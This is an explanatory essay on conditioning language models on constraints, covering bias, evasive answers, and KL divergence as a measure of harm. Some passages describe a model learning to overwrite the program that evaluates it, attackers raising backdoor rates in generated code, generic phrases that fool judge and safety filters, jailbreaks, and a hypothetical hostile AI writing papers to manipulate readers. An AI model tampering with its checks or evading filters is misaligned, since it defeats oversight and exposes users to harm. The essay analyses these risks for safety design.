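Conditioning on a constraint doesn't change the relative probabilities of the texts that satisfy it. Suppose a model must name the capital of Australia in a JSON file, and 30% of its valid files contain "Sydney". The same 30% of files in the target distribution contain "Sydney", because b checks only whether the JSON is valid.

The same applies to social biases, which Elsahar and colleagues stress that language models inherit from their training data. In the biography experiments, the base model wrote about scientists 1.8% of the time and women scientists 0.14% of the time. If the only constraint is that every biography be about a scientist, 7.8% of the target's biographies are about women, close to the 7.4% in the base model's output.

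Conditioning can also make a bias worse, because it preserves the odds between individual valid texts but not between groups of texts. If a style classifier accepts 2% of the biographies of men and 1% of those of women, women's share falls from 7.4% under the original model to 3.8% under the target. This happens even when sampling is exact, because the classifier's unequal acceptance rates are part of the definition of g.

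A distributional constraint can correct a bias that someone has identified and can measure. For example, it can set women's share of biographies at 50%, but it leaves other patterns in place. Suppose that under the base model, the odds that a biography is about a scientist are four times as high for men as for women. If we require half of the biographies to be about women and half to be about scientists, then in the closest distribution two-thirds of the men are scientists but one-third of the women are. The two weights λ change the overall shares, but the ratio of the odds remains four. Removing this association requires a third constraint, on the share of women scientists, and each further association requires another.

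The starting model can also be one that developers have already trained to be accurate and polite. Imposing the constraint changes this model as little as possible, so it preserves the improved accuracy as well as habits such as refusing certain questions or giving every answer the same structure. If the training made some good answers extremely rare, conditioning on the constraint makes them more likely only to the extent that it rules out other answers.

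Starting from the trained model is consistent with the original definition if training reached the optimum for a reward r(x) with a KL penalty weighted by β. Conditioning the trained model then gives a distribution proportional to a(x) exp(r(x)/β) b(x), where a is still the original model. Applying the reward and the constraint together would give the same distribution. But the minimum divergence from the trained model doesn't measure how far training had already moved that model from the original.

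### Side effects of selecting what passes

A constraint raises the share of whatever kind of text is most likely to pass, even when b doesn't test for that kind. If a kind of text makes up a share w of the base model's output and passes at rate r, its share under g is wr/Z.

Suppose a model answers a medical question in detail 60% of the time, briefly 30% and evasively 10%. A detailed answer makes 20 factual claims, a brief one three and an evasive one none. The constraint rejects any answer with a false claim, and each claim is independently true with the same probability.

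| Kind of answer | Base model | Target, if 95% of claims are true | Target, if 80% of claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed (20 claims) | 60% | 38% | 3% |
| Brief (3 claims) | 30% | 45% | 59% |
| Evasive (no claims) | 10% | 17% | 38% |

A perfect sampler produces this shift because an answer with no claims can't contain a false one. The less reliable the base model is, the more the constraint favours answers that avoid the question.

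Real outputs show a milder version of this effect. *Give Up to Get More* (2026), a paper on dividing computing effort among problems, found that correct samples were shorter than incorrect ones in every workload it tested. Keeping only correct samples therefore shortens the average output. Part of the difference comes from the problems, since those with lower pass rates also produced longer outputs. When we condition on each prompt separately, only differences between answers to the same prompt affect the result. Unlike an evasive medical answer, a shorter correct solution may be perfectly good.

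The designer can prevent the shift by adding requirements, such as excluding evasive answers or fixing the three shares at 60%, 30% and 10%. In the 95% case, fixing the shares keeps the detailed answers and raises the minimum KL divergence only slightly, from 0.56 to 0.66 nats. In the 80% case, the minimum rises from 1.35 to 2.88 nats. The designer has to notice the shift first, and it doesn't show up in the satisfaction rate.

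### Rare requirements and their explanations

The formula for shares also applies to the kinds of author or situation that could lie behind a text. *Conditioning Predictive Models* develops this idea for powerful models that have learned to predict the world well. If we condition such a model on observing a text, it should infer the circumstances most likely to have produced it. In 1990, the most likely explanation for an exceptionally strong chess game was two brilliant human players, but by 2022 it was a computer.

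A test becomes dangerous when the ordinary explanation for a paper that passes it is less likely than a strange one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in a million to a hostile superhuman AI writing research papers to manipulate their readers, and that such an AI's papers could always pass our test. If ordinary researchers would pass once in 10,000 attempts, the ordinary explanation remains about 100 times as likely as the hostile AI. If they would pass once in 100 million attempts, the hostile AI becomes about 100 times as likely. A test that requires a complete solution to a famous unsolved problem could be that hard. Sampling more accurately would not help in that case, because g would put most of its probability on the AI's papers.

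The argument holds only if the strange explanation satisfies the requirement far more easily than the ordinary one. A requirement that is merely hard to satisfy isn't enough. If a text must end with a particular eight-digit number chosen at random, every kind of author may be equally unlikely to produce that ending, and their relative shares stay the same.

It also needs a model that represents hidden causes in roughly this way, and the direct evidence in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is thin. Given the title of a paper promising a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims, one GPT-3.5 model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also described the paper as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote that the paper presented one. Another GPT-3.5 model ended an article on the future of AI by attributing it to "an AI writer".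 *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that these models had been fine-tuned, which complicates the interpretation. The examples show that small changes to a prompt can change the apparent author, but they don't show that the models weighed explanations by their probability.

The result also depends on how developers apply the constraint. In rejection sampling, the base model never receives the requirement, so a text from the hostile AI can appear only if the base model already produces such texts unprompted. A prompt changes the model's predictions of what comes next, and it is hard to tell which circumstances the model infers from the prompt. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty.

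*Conditioning Predictive Models* raises the more reassuring possibility that a model asked for unusually good research might infer a world in which the field is further ahead. That would limit how strange the explanation could become. The paper also proposes adding details that make advanced AI less likely, such as a war that destroys chip factories. But if a hostile AI could fake any evidence, these details can't reduce its probability below the model's initial estimate that one already exists. They may instead raise that probability if they are less likely than the hostile AI initially was.

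The paper also proposes limiting requests to work that people might plausibly have produced. Splitting a task into smaller requests can also make each one less improbable. Feeding an answer back to the model as established research doesn't have this benefit, because a year's progress appearing overnight is itself an improbable observation. These measures limit what a user can obtain from the model, so they are worthwhile only if future models generalise as the argument assumes.

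### KL divergence and harm

KL divergence compares the probabilities of strings, not their meanings. Suppose a model that writes software inserts a hidden security hole, or backdoor, in one program in a million. An attacker sets a distributional constraint that raises this rate to one in a thousand. The closest distribution that meets the constraint is only 0.006 nats from the base model, but a million programs would contain about 1,000 backdoors instead of one.

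Suppose a style guide forbids contractions, and a report has 50 places where the model is equally likely to write a contraction, such as "don't", or its full form. The base model complies once in 2⁵⁰ reports, so the minimum divergence is 50 · log 2 ≈ 34.7 nats, even though using the full forms changes no sentence's meaning.

With a hard constraint, closeness does give some protection. Since g divides the probability of every valid text by Z, the fraction of the base model's outputs that pass, it can make an event at most 1/Z times as likely as under the base model. If 90% of outputs pass, a harmful event can become at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit is weak for a demanding constraint such as "amazing", where 1/Z is 435. It doesn't apply to the backdoor example, because a distributional constraint can give a rare feature a very large weight.

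The limit also applies only to increases. Suppose 1% of a model's answers to a question about headaches tell the reader which symptoms require an ambulance, and a constraint against alarming language removes all of those answers. The resulting divergence is only 0.01 nats. A designer who wants to keep the warning has to require it, in every answer or in some share of them, because the KL divergence is the same whichever 1% of outputs the constraint removes.

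### Consequences outside the text

A test applied only to the text can't check facts that the text doesn't determine. The command to delete an old backup is harmless if the new backup works and disastrous if it doesn't, but the string is the same either way. *Conditioning Predictive Models* makes the same point with a camera in a vault. Conditioning on a picture of a diamond leaves open whether the diamond is there or a thief has put a screen in front of the lens.

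Giving b more information helps with some of these cases. It could query the backup system before approving the command, or evaluate a whole conversation instead of a single reply. For an AI agent that acts through software tools, b could evaluate the full record of actions and results. But rejection sampling discards failed attempts, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. The attempts would have to run in a simulation, and the guarantee would then cover only the simulated results.

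Conditioning on results also raises the problem that came up with prompts, since the agent controls its actions but not the world's response. Suppose an agent buys a lottery ticket on 1% of days. With a ticket, it gains £1,000 once in 10,000 days, and without one, once in ten million days. If we condition the whole record on gaining £1,000, the agent buys a ticket on 91% of days and gains £1,000 every day. If we then copy only its actions, it still buys a ticket on 91% of days, but each ticket still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning.

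An agent may also be able to change the test. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a model in training could overwrite the program that evaluated it. It learned to do so in 99.9% of cases, while only 1.2% of its answers were correct. The definition of g assumes that b stays fixed, so the program that computes b has to run where the agent can't alter it.

### Safety policies

Kim and colleagues suggest that GUARD, which filters the outputs of a trained proposal, could enforce ethical guidelines and protect against jailbreaks (prompts designed to obtain prohibited content). They argue that it could do this with little loss of helpfulness.

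Every output is guaranteed to pass b, but this guarantees compliance with the policy only if b expresses the policy correctly. Kim and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that GUARD could still produce undesirable outputs if b wrongly accepts them, and they leave the design of b outside the scope of their work. Their experiments tested constraints requiring the word "amazing" or a positive story ending, not a safety policy, so using GUARD for safety remains a proposal.

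The proposal works best for rules that a program can check exactly, such as never printing a particular password. Even then, a model could reveal the password by spelling it backwards, so b must also cover the likely encodings. For a rule against dangerous advice, b would be a classifier, and its errors would affect what the user sees.

Jailbreaks make those errors more frequent. The filter in the earlier example misses 5% of harmful answers and wrongly rejects 1% of harmless ones. On ordinary prompts, where 1% of answers are harmful, 0.05% of the answers it accepts are harmful. If a jailbreak raises the share of harmful answers to 90%, that figure rises to 31%.

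Attackers can also look for answers that the filter tends to miss. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and generic opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, as a judge of correctness, to accept 80.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 14.6% for GPT-4o. A safety filter may have different weaknesses, but a user could ask the model to begin its answer with any phrase known to fool the filter.

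Exact sampling from g is a poor policy against the jailbreak because it keeps drawing until an answer passes the filter. If the system instead draws one answer and refuses the request when the filter rejects it, the jailbreak succeeds in 4.5% of attempts rather than 31%. On ordinary prompts, the same rule refuses about 2% of requests.
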